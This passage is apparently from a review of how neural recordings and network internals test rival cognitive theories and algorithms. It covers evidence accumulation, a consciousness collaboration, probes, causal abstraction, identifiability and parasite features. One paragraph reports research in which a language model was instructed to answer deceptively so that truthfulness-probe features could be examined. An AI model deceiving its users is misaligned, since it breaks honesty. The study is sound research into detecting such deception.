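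The researchers combined the neurons' activity into a signal, one number that changed over time. On single trials the signal wandered up and down. Across trials with the same motion strength, its variance grew over time, and its values at different moments were correlated in much the way that an accumulation of random evidence would predict. The signal also predicted the monkey's choice and how long the choice would take. Once the researchers took account of the signal's value at 550 milliseconds, its earlier values predicted much less, as they should if the later value contains the earlier evidence plus whatever has arrived since.

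On their own, the variance and correlations don't rule out a sudden decision. Suppose the combined signal jumped once, up or down with equal probability, at a moment equally likely to fall anywhere in the period. Its variance would grow at a steady rate, and its correlations would be exactly those of a gradual random walk, but the individual traces would be flat before and after the jump. Steinemann and colleagues' traces wander throughout, although noise could partly hide a jump. Together with the shape experiments, these traces make gradual accumulation by the population considerably more likely. Talluri and Nienborg (2024), in their commentary *Tracking the evolution of a single choice*, also take the recordings as further evidence for gradual accumulation.

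This still leaves open what individual neurons do. Latimer and colleagues had pointed out that a population could ramp even if its neurons each stepped at different times on the same trial. This may not matter for a cognitive theory, because if the population accumulates evidence, so does the monkey, whether or not individual neurons step. A step by the whole population would have mattered more, because it could have meant that the monkey waits for one informative moment in the motion and ignores the rest.

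Recent work also tests how much the recordings depend on the task. In *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations*, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2026) trained monkeys to look at a neutral target when they had reached a decision, and to report what they had decided only later. In this task, the neural activity was organised into distinct but coordinated representations. The single number that worked so well in 2024 may therefore partly result from having monkeys report everything with one eye movement.

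### Predictions agreed in advance

In the disputes over categories and decisions, each research group chose its own experiment. The Cogitate Consortium instead asked supporters of two theories of consciousness to agree on an experiment, on what each theory predicted, and on what would count as failure. Researchers who supported neither theory collected and analysed the data. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) describes the plan, and *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

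According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the prefrontal cortex plays a central role. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how strongly a network's parts, taken as a whole, influence one another, and its supporters think the relevant network is mainly towards the back of the cortex. The experiment tested the claims about location and timing that supporters had added as bridging assumptions, but did not test either theory's mathematical or computational core.

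The 256 participants viewed faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The researchers recorded brain activity in 120 of them with fMRI and in 102 with magnetoencephalography, which measures magnetic fields outside the head. The other 34 were patients with electrodes inside the skull. Participants watched for a few target images, so the researchers could examine responses to other images that were clearly visible but irrelevant to the task.

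| Question | Integrated information theory | Workspace theory | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which areas hold information about what people see? | Areas at the back; prefrontal areas add nothing | Prefrontal areas must hold it too | Both held information about category; prefrontal areas held little or none about orientation |
| How does the brain maintain it? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the experience | Prefrontal activity rises briefly when an image appears and again when it disappears | 25 of 657 electrodes at the back tracked duration; none of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed both predicted rises |
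| Which areas synchronise? | Early and later visual areas, throughout | Later visual areas and prefrontal cortex, briefly | No sustained synchrony at the back; the agreed measure found none of the predicted prefrontal synchrony, but a second measure found some |

The missing response when images disappeared is a problem for the workspace theory. Weak measurements are unlikely to explain it, since 123 prefrontal electrodes responded when images appeared, and the same analysis found the predicted double response at 10 electrodes elsewhere. A supporter could reply that participants hardly noticed when an irrelevant image vanished, so its disappearance never entered the workspace. But the theory's supporters had accepted the test beforehand, which makes this reply less convincing.

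Integrated information theory failed on synchrony, which was also a critical test. Many theories of vision would lead us to expect that some visual areas stay active while an image is on the screen, so the theory's success on duration barely favors it over them (the likelihood ratio is close to 1).

Ferrante and colleagues concluded that the results substantially challenge both theories. But the results may not favor either theory over the other. Suppose, with invented figures, that the missing prefrontal response had a 30% chance under the workspace theory and a 90% chance under its rival, and that these chances were reversed for the missing synchrony. If the two results are independent under each theory, their likelihood ratios cancel out. Together, though, they would favor a third theory under which each result had a 90% chance by 3 to 1 over either of the first two.

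*Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) notes that the consortium declined to declare a winner and that supporters of the workspace theory published their own interpretation of the data. It also points out that some other theories make the same prediction about prefrontal cortex, so a failure of that prediction counts against them too. The adversarial method is still in use. In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) plan to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice.

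### What makes a recording more decisive

Few studies test theories this directly. A survey by Tressoldi and his co-authors found few sound tests of cognitive theories, but it covered only 2007 to 2011. *Testing cognitive theories with multivariate pattern analysis of neuroimaging data* (2023) reviews newer work on topics from attention and memory to emotion and movement. It argues that analysing whole patterns of activity makes it easier to test what theories predict about particular items or events. But it discusses selected studies and doesn't count how many tested a theory, so it doesn't show whether the proportion has risen.

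Quantitative models helped most in the categorisation and decision studies. A model that predicts a value for every object or moment can be wrong in many more ways than a theory that predicts only "different activity", which almost any difference would fit. Researchers can also simulate data from each model and check that their analysis identifies the model that produced them. Recordings of single trials matter when the theories disagree about something that averaging hides, such as whether activity changes in steps or ramps. Finer recordings would not have helped much with the reasoning studies, because it was unclear what some of the theories predicted.

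Agreeing on predictions in advance stops supporters from deciding afterwards that their theory had allowed for the result, but it does not make the predictions precise. Ferrante and colleagues call for a quantitative framework for testing theories. The dispute about categories already has quantitative models but lacks an agreed test. Its two sides would need to choose the categories together before scanning anyone, since that choice may determine which model does better.

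## How to test whether a neural network runs a given algorithm

Many of the difficulties in the brain studies came from poor access to the brain's internal states. Researchers can read and change every internal state of an artificial network, but this does not entirely remove Coltheart's problem. A theory about information and operations implies nothing about activations until someone specifies how those information states and operations correspond to activations.

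### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, which engineers already understand completely. They used a simulation that gives the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment. The chip's three "behaviours" were booting the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

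A microprocessor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out, such as an adder that sums two stored numbers. Jonas and Kording wanted to see how much of this process the methods of neuroscience would recover.

They first disabled the transistors one at a time. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and the remaining 385 each mattered to only one or two games. The transistors carry out simple functions, such as parts of an adder, that are not specific to any game, so it would be a mistake to call one of these 385 a "Donkey Kong transistor", as a neuroscientist might be tempted to do.

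Recordings were misleading in a similar way. Some transistors switched on more or less often depending on the brightness of the latest pixel, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording present was directly involved in setting that brightness. Another method checks whether activity in one part of the chip helps to predict later activity in another. It correctly showed that the registers (small stores for numbers) influence the accumulator, but for Pitfall it missed the influence in the other direction.

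The most successful method compressed the activity of all the transistors into six signals. Some of these followed the chip's clock, and one followed whether the chip was reading from memory or writing to it. These are real variables in the chip's operation, but Jonas and Kording recognised them by comparing the six signals with 25 known signals. None of the methods revealed the chip's cycle of fetching, decoding and executing instructions.

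Jonas and Kording's analyses of a microprocessor are a better argument against trying to discover an algorithm from data alone than against using internal activity to test one. None of the analyses started from two rival accounts of the chip. Jonas and Kording expected that a hypothesis with the right structure would be reasonably easy to test, and that someone who looked specifically for an adder might find it.

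### Why reading a variable is not enough

A researcher might first check whether the network holds the information that the algorithm would need. This is done by training a probe, a small program that predicts some property from the network's activations. The program that Mack and colleagues trained on brain scans was also a probe.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on network internals, gives two reasons why an accurate probe doesn't show that a network uses a property. The probe may have picked up something that only correlates with the property, as a word's frequency correlates with its part of speech. Or the network may represent the property, but later layers never use it.

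*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that on trials where a language model chose the wrong answer, a probe of its final layer identified the right one 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. The model therefore contained information about the right answer on many of the trials it got wrong.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested how far a language model uses the features that a truthfulness probe detects. The model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, was instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. The researchers broke its activations into thousands of features and ranked these twice, by how closely each lined up with the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high on both flipped 10.5% of the answers on average,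 compared with 5.9% for the same number of features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe and 1% for random ones. On statements not used for the ranking, the first two figures were closer, at 12.2% and 8.5%. So a feature's importance to the probe was some, but not strong, evidence that the model used it.

Probes can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations at the objects' positions changed the models' answers, even though probes recovered little about the count from those activations. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the same positions, but replacing the activations there did not change the answers.

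### Two algorithms and one swap

Causal abstraction directly tests whether a network uses a given algorithm. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) describe three steps in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. The first is to write the candidate algorithm as a causal model, which is a set of variables, each with a rule for computing its value from those of others. The second is to align these variables with parts of the network. The third is to check by experiment whether matching changes to the model and the network have matching effects.

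In their 2025 paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues work through a task that psychologists have used to study abstract reasoning in infants and animals. There are two pairs of items, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. If each item is a 0 or a 1, there are 16 possible inputs. One candidate, the two-check algorithm, has these variables:

- B1 is 1 if the first pair matches, and 0 otherwise.
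- B2 is 1 if the second pair matches, and 0 otherwise.
- The answer is "yes" if B1 and B2 are equal.

The paper also describes a rival, which can be called the one-step algorithm:

- D1 is 1 if the first pair matches, and 0 otherwise.
- D2 is 1 if the correct answer is "yes", which the algorithm works out from all four items at once.
- The answer is "yes" if D2 is 1.

The one-step algorithm never uses D1. Both algorithms answer all 16 inputs correctly, so behaviour can't distinguish them. A probe for whether the first pair matches can't distinguish them either, because both algorithms hold that information.

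The network in the example has four inputs, x1 to x4, and two layers of four units. The first layer takes differences within each pair, and the unit that subtracts the second input from the first, described earlier, is one of its four:

- h1 = max(0, x1 − x2) and h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)
- h3 = max(0, x3 − x4) and h4 = max(0, x4 − x3)

The second layer compares the sizes of the two differences and also passes each on:

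- k1 = max(0, h1 + h2 − h3 − h4) and k2 = max(0, h3 + h4 − h1 − h2)
- k3 = h1 + h2 and k4 = h3 + h4

The output is max(0, k1 + k2 − 0.99k3 − 0.99k4), and the network's answer is "yes" if this is 0.

The alignment map pairs B1 with h1 and h2. At most one of these two units can be above zero, so they are equal only when the first pair matches. Under the map, equal values mean B1 = 1. The map pairs B2 with h3 and h4 in the same way. The second layer has no counterpart in the algorithm.

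An interchange intervention needs a base input, which the network is processing, and a source input, which supplies the replacement values. Suppose the base is 1, 1, 0, 0, where both pairs match, and the source is 1, 0, 0, 1, where neither does. The experimenter runs the network on the source, copies the values of h1 and h2, and pastes them into the run on the base.

| Run | h1 to h4 | k1 to k4 | Output | Answer |
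|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Source | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Base with h1 and h2 from the source | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | No |

The two-check algorithm predicts the "no" because its B1 now indicates that the first pair differs, while B2 still indicates that the second pair matches. If h1 and h2 held the unused D1 of the one-step algorithm, changing them would have left the answer at "yes". If they held the final answer, the network would have given the source's answer, which was also "yes".

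Without measurement noise, a single swap can refute a hypothesis, which a single psychology experiment almost never can. But the swap refutes an algorithm combined with an alignment map, so a supporter of the one-step algorithm could still argue that D1 is somewhere else in the network.

The swap must also produce different results under the algorithms being compared. The 2021 paper gives the example of a network that adds three numbers, perhaps by summing the first two and then adding the third. If the base is 1, 2, 3 and the source is 4, 5, 6, replacing the base's stored sum with the source's would give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the network instead summed the last two numbers first and stored that total in the same place, the swap would give 1 + 5 + 6, which is also 12. Changing the source to 4, 5, 9 would distinguish the two algorithms, giving 12 for the first and 15 for the second.

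Researchers therefore try many swaps and report the interchange-intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. In the equality network, there are 256 ways to choose a base and a source for swapping h1 and h2. The two-check algorithm predicts the output correctly for all 256. The one-step algorithm, with D1 aligned to the same units, does so for 128, or 50%, because in half the cases the swap doesn't change whether the first pair matches. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) builds a larger network for a version of the task with three shapes. The network's weights were chosen to implement the two-check algorithm, and the algorithm correctly predicts the result of every possible swap, including 531,441 that replace both variables at once, all checked by computer.

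### What the alignment map assumes

Training rarely produces a network in which separate units hold separate variables. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network that should answer "true" only if both of its inputs, p and q, are 1. Its two hidden units have activations of about 0.94p − 0.34q and 0.34p + 0.94q, so each depends on both inputs. The network answers "true" if the two activations add up to more than 1.8.

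Suppose a researcher aligns the first unit with p and the second with q. The base has p = 0 and q = 1, and the source has p = 1 and q = 1. Replacing the base's p with the source's should make the answer "true". But the first unit's activation is 0.60 on the source, and the second unit's is 0.94 on the base. These add up to only 1.54, so the network answers "false". The network seems not to represent p and q separately.

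Each unit holds a mixture of p and q. If the researcher treats the two activations as a point on a plane and rotates the axes by 20 degrees, one coordinate equals p and the other equals q. Swapping the first coordinate and rotating back gives activations of 0.60 and 1.28, which add up to 1.88, and the network outputs "true". The algorithm now passes the test, although only the alignment map has changed.

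The alignment map plays the same role here as systematicity does in brain imaging. Without a map, an algorithm cannot be used to predict what a swap will do, and a surprising result can mean that either the algorithm or the map is wrong. But an alignment map is more specific than Henson's weak systematicity because it specifies which internal states stand for which variable. Researchers also usually search for the map instead of assuming it, so they can test it on inputs they did not use in the search.

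If the search allows very flexible maps, it can find one that makes an algorithm fit when it shouldn't. Geiger and colleagues show in the 2025 paper that even the one-step algorithm counts as implementing the two-check algorithm under a suitable map. The map identifies B1 with D1 and sets B2 to 1 whenever D1 and D2 are equal. Changing B1 while keeping B2 the same then requires changing both D1 and D2, so the answer changes as it would in the two-check algorithm. Many people would still deny that the one-step algorithm checks the pairs separately and compares the results.

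Researchers usually limit the search to linear maps, such as rotations, which assumes that networks store variables along directions in activation space. The assumption often seems to work, but some small networks trained to repeat sequences store symbols in a way that no linear map can separate. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, conclude that causal abstraction is uninformative without some assumption about how networks encode information, because an unrestricted map can align almost any network with any algorithm.

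### Scores for trained networks

The 2023 study by Geiger and colleagues trained a network on the equality task and searched for the best rotation for each of three candidate algorithms. One computes both equalities, another computes only the left equality before working out the answer, and the third merely stores the first item. These were the best scores in the first layer of a network with 16 units per layer:

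| Candidate algorithm | Interchange-intervention accuracy |
|---|---|
| Computes both equalities | 1.00 |
| Computes the left equality | 0.90 |
| Stores the first item | 0.52 |

Any network that computes both equalities also computes the left one, so the left-equality algorithm is not much of an alternative to the first. The useful comparison is with the third algorithm, which scored about as well as guessing. The rotation mattered a great deal. Without it, when the researchers searched for groups of individual units to represent the two equalities, the best score was 0.60.

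The researchers computed these scores on the same data they used to fit the rotations, which could have inflated the scores. But Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment with separate test data and found a similar pattern for linear maps. Geiger and colleagues also tried their search on untrained networks. The score stayed at chance in small networks but rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the input, because there was more random structure to search. A high score from a very wide layer is therefore weaker evidence that the network runs the algorithm.

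A network can score perfectly for one algorithm while running a different one. The same study examined BERT, a language model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. An algorithm with a variable for whether the first word entails the second scored 1.00. But a second search, within the part of the network aligned with that variable, found separate representations of the two words and scored up to 0.98. The network seems to store both words there and compute their relation in a later step. The same check on the equality network found no representations of the individual items, so that network seems to store the relation itself.

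*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the method to Alpaca, a much larger language model, with a search that also learns how much of the network each variable occupies. Researchers no longer have to try each size in turn, but they still have to supply the algorithm.

### Finding the circuit first

Researchers can also start from the network and look for a circuit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) defines a circuit as a part of the network that contains at least one path from the inputs to the outputs. A circuit's error is the share of inputs on which its output differs from the full network's. Researchers look for a small circuit with a low error, then try to work out what its parts compute.

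The equality network contains such a circuit. If an experimenter deletes k3 and k4, the output is k1 + k2, which is 0 when the two differences have the same size. The answers to all 16 inputs stay the same, so the circuit's error is zero. But the circuit can fail on other numbers. For the input 3, 1, 0, 1, neither pair matches, and the full network correctly answers "yes", but the smaller circuit answers "no" because the differences have sizes 2 and 1. A circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour on one set of inputs may therefore leave out parts that the network needs for others.

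Starting with the circuit can turn up a mechanism that nobody had proposed, but a low error shows only that this part of the network is enough to produce the behaviour, and researchers still have to interpret what it does. Starting with the algorithm suits a dispute between theories better, because researchers can derive each theory's predictions about the same swaps before performing them. But they can test only the algorithms they have thought of, and Méloux and colleagues know of no systematic way to choose which ones to test. In the very small networks Méloux and colleagues studied, several incompatible explanations had perfect scores under each approach.

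## Whether a network's internals single out one algorithm

If several incompatible explanations of a network pass the tests for a good explanation, the tests can't show which is right. Méloux and colleagues, borrowing a term from statistics, call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that passes under fixed standards. They count two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms for the same behaviour, or if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. A difference in location matters much less in a dispute between cognitive theories, which make no claim about where each operation happens.

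### Counting the explanations of one small network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three units each, so a computer could check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They also found an average of about 536 consistent ways to read the units in each circuit as logic gates, or 45,543 in all.

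A unit can easily have more than one interpretation. Suppose a unit has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and its activation is their sum. Someone who counts any activation above 0.5 as "on" will conclude that the unit detects whether at least one input is 1, while someone who sets the cut-off at 1.5 will conclude that it detects whether both are. The interpretations of later units have to be consistent with this choice, but many combinations of interpretations are.

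These readings only have to fit the activations. Swaps are a stricter test because they show which differences affect the rest of the network, but they did not single out one algorithm either. XOR can be built from simpler gates in many ways. For example, a system could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first" and accept either. Méloux and colleagues tested only two candidate algorithms on the network and found 159 alignment maps with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

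This is more worrying for a dispute between theories than the number of circuits, because two named rivals passed the same test. But XOR offers few chances to rule out an algorithm, because apart from some added noise the network has only four inputs, and so only 16 pairs of base and source.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignment maps from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one such map. When networks were trained to compute several logic functions at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of functions rose to four, with no clear change after that. Language models also have to do many things with the same units, so they may also have fewer explanations, but they are very different from networks that compute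 six logic functions.

The researchers could not count every circuit in a realistic network, so they trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and searched only its last few layers. They found 3,209 working circuits there. Each one forms a working circuit for the whole network when combined with the complete earlier layers, so the whole network has at least that many. The test did not examine what the circuits compute, so they might all carry out the same algorithm.

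### A proof that unrestricted maps can fit anything

In their 2025 paper, Sutter and colleagues proved that if an alignment map can take any form, a network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm that solves it. The proof requires five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered, as sentences and digital images can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
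- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would lead to it.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a spare unit in each layer.
- The network gives the correct output for every input.

The proof works through the network one layer at a time. The equality task, which has 16 possible inputs, illustrates the main idea. The example needs a network that solves the task and has different activations for each input. (The hand-built network described earlier does not qualify, because its first layer is all zeros for both 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 0, 0.) The inputs are numbered from 1 to 16, and the map translates each state of a layer into two coordinates that both equal the input's number. Input 13 becomes (13, 13), so either coordinate alone is enough to work out the value of any variable in any algorithm for the task.

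Let the first coordinate stand for the variable to be swapped. Suppose the base is 1, 1, 0, 0, which is input 13, and the source is 1, 0, 0, 1, which is input 10. The swap produces (10, 13), a pair that never occurs when the network runs normally, so nothing yet determines which activations it should translate back into. If the researcher is testing the two-check algorithm, which predicts "no", the map can translate the pair into activations that make the rest of the network answer "no". If the researcher is testing the one-step algorithm, which predicts "yes", a different map can translate it into activations that lead to "yes". The same method works for all 240 pairs of different numbers, so both algorithms score 100%.

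A map like this computes the algorithm's steps itself, so the network only has to have a distinct state for each input and some way to reach each answer.

Sutter and colleagues then tested whether a computer could learn such maps from examples. They used small neural networks as non-linear maps and compared them with linear maps. On the equality task, linear maps scored much worse in the network's third layer than in its first, which seemed to show where the network held the two equalities. Non-linear maps had close to perfect scores in every layer. They also scored over 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

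The language task was to complete sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to the other person, the model should name Juana. The candidate algorithm has a variable for the order in which the names appear. With non-linear maps, the algorithm reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on language models with random weights. These models could not do the task, so they did not meet the theorem's last assumption.

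Simpler maps were enough as training went on. In a model with 410 million weights, an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly throughout training. One- and two-layer maps eventually reached perfect scores, but a linear map came close only once the model was fully trained, and its score rose roughly in step with the model's performance. This suggests that training produced something like the algorithm's variable in a form that simple maps could extract. Sutter and colleagues shared that intuition but could not give a formal argument for it.

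### An older argument about rocks

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that if a system runs a program whenever someone can match its successive states to the program's, then almost anything that changes runs almost any program. A rock warming in the sun, for example, passes through a series of states that someone could label "fetch", "add" and "store". John Searle made a similar argument in 1992.

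David Chalmers replied that the system must have a separate part for each part of the computation, and that the causal relations between its parts must match those in the computation. The labels on the rock fail this test because they don't specify what the rock would have done if one of its states had been different.

Causal abstraction includes these requirements, but Geiger and colleagues note in their paper on computational explanation that the theorem gives a stronger triviality argument that still works despite them. The maps in the proof specify the effect of every swap, and every swap has the effect the algorithm predicts. So causal conditions alone do not rule out contrived maps.

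### Random networks as a control

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found voxels that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared significant by chance.

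The paper recommends a similar check for artificial networks, which is to rerun the whole analysis on a network of the same design with random weights. The probability that a trained network would score higher than 20 random ones by chance is at most 1 in 21, or just under 5%. The check often takes little computation, and it can prevent serious mistakes. For example, even when BERT's weights were random, a probe of the network could predict whether film reviews were positive better than guessing would.

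With very flexible maps, the algorithm for the language task scored close to 100% on both trained and random models. A high score was therefore about equally probable whether or not the model had learned the algorithm (a likelihood ratio close to 1). The linear maps did better on this check because they gave high scores only for trained models.

Conclusions about what units encode can depend on the choice of control. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 units in a small language model that was choosing between possible capital cities. Setting these units to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random units had almost no effect. However, replacing the selected units' activations with those from questions about other countries had almost no effect either. The activations were nearly constant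 from one question to the next, so there was no evidence that the units carried the answer.

Controls also can't distinguish between two algorithms that both do better on trained networks than on random ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as the deeper problem and identifies two possible causes. Researchers may allow too many kinds of explanation, in which case they should allow fewer. Or the network may have several pathways that can each produce the behaviour, in which case researchers need more varied interventions. Adding interventions never increases the number of explanations that fit perfectly, but it may not reduce that number to one.

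### Allowing only linear maps

The most direct reply to the theorem is to forbid the maps it relies on. Researchers already tend to use linear maps. Geiger and colleagues support this choice by arguing that if a linear map can read a variable from a layer, later parts of the network can probably read it easily too. They knew of no pretrained large language model that had been shown to hold a causal variable in a non-linear form, although small networks sometimes do.

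Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that this restriction does not solve the problem. A parasite feature is a false variable that a map creates by joining two unrelated directions in a network's activations, one that distinguishes inputs and another that changes the output.

Addition provides an example. Someone who adds 27 and 64 on paper carries a 1 from the ones column to the tens column, and a network might have a variable for this carry. Suppose, for illustration, that a layer has two directions:

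- Along the first, the activation *c* is 1 if there is a carry and 0 if there isn't, but nothing later in the network uses it.
- Along the second, the activation *t* is 0 for every normal input. Changing it by 1 changes the answer by 10.

A linear map can describe the layer by the coordinates *c* and *t* − *c*. These are 1 and −1 for 27 + 64, and 0 and 0 for 18 + 11, which has no carry. Copying the first coordinate from 18 + 11 into the run on 27 + 64 gives 0 and −1, which translates back into *c* = 0 and *t* = −1. The answer falls from 91 to 81, as it would if the network had used a carry variable and the experimenter had set it to 0, even though only the map connects *c* to *t*.

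Sutter and colleagues found a parasite of this kind in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta that adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. Removing the two directions reduced its accuracy only to 98.8%, so the model hardly needs them for addition. Maps of the same kind could also make the supposed carry change the answer by amounts other than 10, which would not happen in any sensible algorithm for addition. This is strong evidence that the maps supplied the connection.

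Allowing only rotations would have prevented the mistake, because rotations alone had failed to find a carry variable in this model. But the paper proves that rotations can also produce parasites, under narrower conditions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses linear maps that can't magnify activations. This limit would exclude some parasites, but not those produced by rotations, which don't magnify activations.

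### Asking for more than a high score

Geiger and colleagues accept that even a contrived map can show that a network implements an algorithm, because it gives an experimenter real control over the network. But they think some of these implementations explain little. They think it would be hard to ask for more than such an implementation if the goal were only to explain a fixed list of a system's responses at one time. But researchers usually want to know what the system will do with new inputs or after more training.

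Suppose a child succeeds at the equality task with pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If she checks each pair for sameness and then compares the results, she should also succeed with arrows, as long as she can tell up from down. If she fails, she was probably using a narrower method. Similarly, an account of a network should still hold for inputs that researchers did not use to find the map.

This requirement counts against the very flexible maps. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could find it from a sample of inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained their maps for the language task on one set of names and tested them on another, the scores were low. The requirement is less effective against parasites. The carry parasite still worked on sums not used to train the map, because any new sum with a carry looks the same along the first direction. Researchers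 needed a method other than trying more sums to expose it.

Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the whole network, so researchers would have to show that anything they leave out makes no difference. This would help with the carry parasite, because anyone who claimed that the two directions held the carry would have to explain how the model adds almost as well without them. However, language models can sometimes compensate for the loss of a component they normally use, so the removal test can also count against a correct explanation. For this reason, Sutter and colleagues treat their removal result as strong evidence, not proof.

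Preferring the simplest explanation does not reliably single out one algorithm. Méloux and colleagues still found many incompatible circuits when they considered only the smallest ones. It would also be odd to reject a completely different account because it needed one extra unit.

Researchers could also give up on finding a single explanation and ask only for useful ones. Physicists do this with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics. The two describe the world differently but make the same predictions, so physicists use whichever is more convenient. Someone who only wants to change a model's answers can likewise use either of two explanations that give equal control. But this approach would not tell a psychologist whether a system uses one process or two.

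*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a middle position. Researchers are free to choose which interventions an explanation should predict, which kinds of explanation to allow and how to measure errors. Once they have chosen, which explanation does best is an objective question. If several tie, the paper says researchers should report them all.

### When the choice is between named rivals

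Disputes about cognitive processes usually involve two or three named theories, and evidence can favour one of them even if thousands of other explanations also fit. The presence of many circuits in a network is not much of a problem for these disputes, as long as the circuits do the same thing.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this in five language models. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by producing "D" after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers extracted 75 circuits, using common words for some and rarer words for others. They found no reliable evidence of more than one computation, although the circuits had different connections, which could easily have suggested that the models copy common and rare words in different ways. Connections found with one group of words also helped with the others, and activations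 could be swapped between groups. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most groups achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

Their methods could detect a real difference. They trained small networks to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue: copy an item from the prompt, or ignore the prompt and answer from memory. In the six networks where separate tests confirmed that the rules relied on different components, the circuits differed in both their connections and what they did. This is close to what a dispute between theories requires, although the two rules also produce different answers, while rival theories often predict the same ones.

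Yavuz found a similar variety of locations in three language models that answered two-step questions. One question led from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and from him to the villain, Scar. Copying 12 activations from a question about the hero usually made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar". In 17 of the 28 cases where the preference switched, two groups with no units in common were each enough to cause the switch. Such pairs were more common when the model had been less sure of its answer, though Yavuz chose the cutoff for "less sure" after seeing some of the results. These pairs undermine any claim to have found *the* units responsible, but both groups could be part of the same two-step process.

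*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) argues that even when a network and an algorithm agree under matching interventions, this agreement may not determine where the network represents each variable. A cognitive theory does not have to specify those locations.

It is a much bigger problem if both rivals fit perfectly, because the test then can't decide between them. This happened with the two algorithms for XOR, and the theorem shows that, under its assumptions, it can always happen when maps are unrestricted. If only one theory fits perfectly, the result favours it over the other, but considering only those two is still an assumption. Parasites create a different risk, because a theory can beat its rival with a variable that the network doesn't use.

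Researchers can reduce these risks by choosing the permitted maps before they see any scores and using the same kind for each theory. They should also check whether the winning theory wins by as much on random networks. In the equality task, the algorithm that only stores the first item did no better than chance when the maps were linear. It still scored only about 50% with non-linear maps, although the theorem suggests a perfect map should exist. Sutter and colleagues think their maps were too small to find it, because the network did seem to hold the first item. The gap between this algorithm and the one that computes both equalities may therefore depend partly on how hard each map is to learn.

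Whether two algorithms count as rivals can depend on which maps a researcher allows. For example, the map that makes the one-step algorithm count as an implementation of the two-check algorithm is not linear. A researcher who allows only linear maps can look for evidence that decides between the two, but if she allows any map, she must accept that a network running the one-step algorithm also runs the two-check algorithm.

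## Rival accounts of how small networks do modular addition

In modular addition, the count starts again after a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, for example, six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 modulo 12. Researchers have proposed rival algorithms for how small neural networks do modular addition and have written them as formulas, so anyone can work out exactly where their predictions differ.

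Each network takes two numbers, *a* and *b*, and scores every possible answer, *c*. Its output is the answer with the highest score.

### The Clock algorithm

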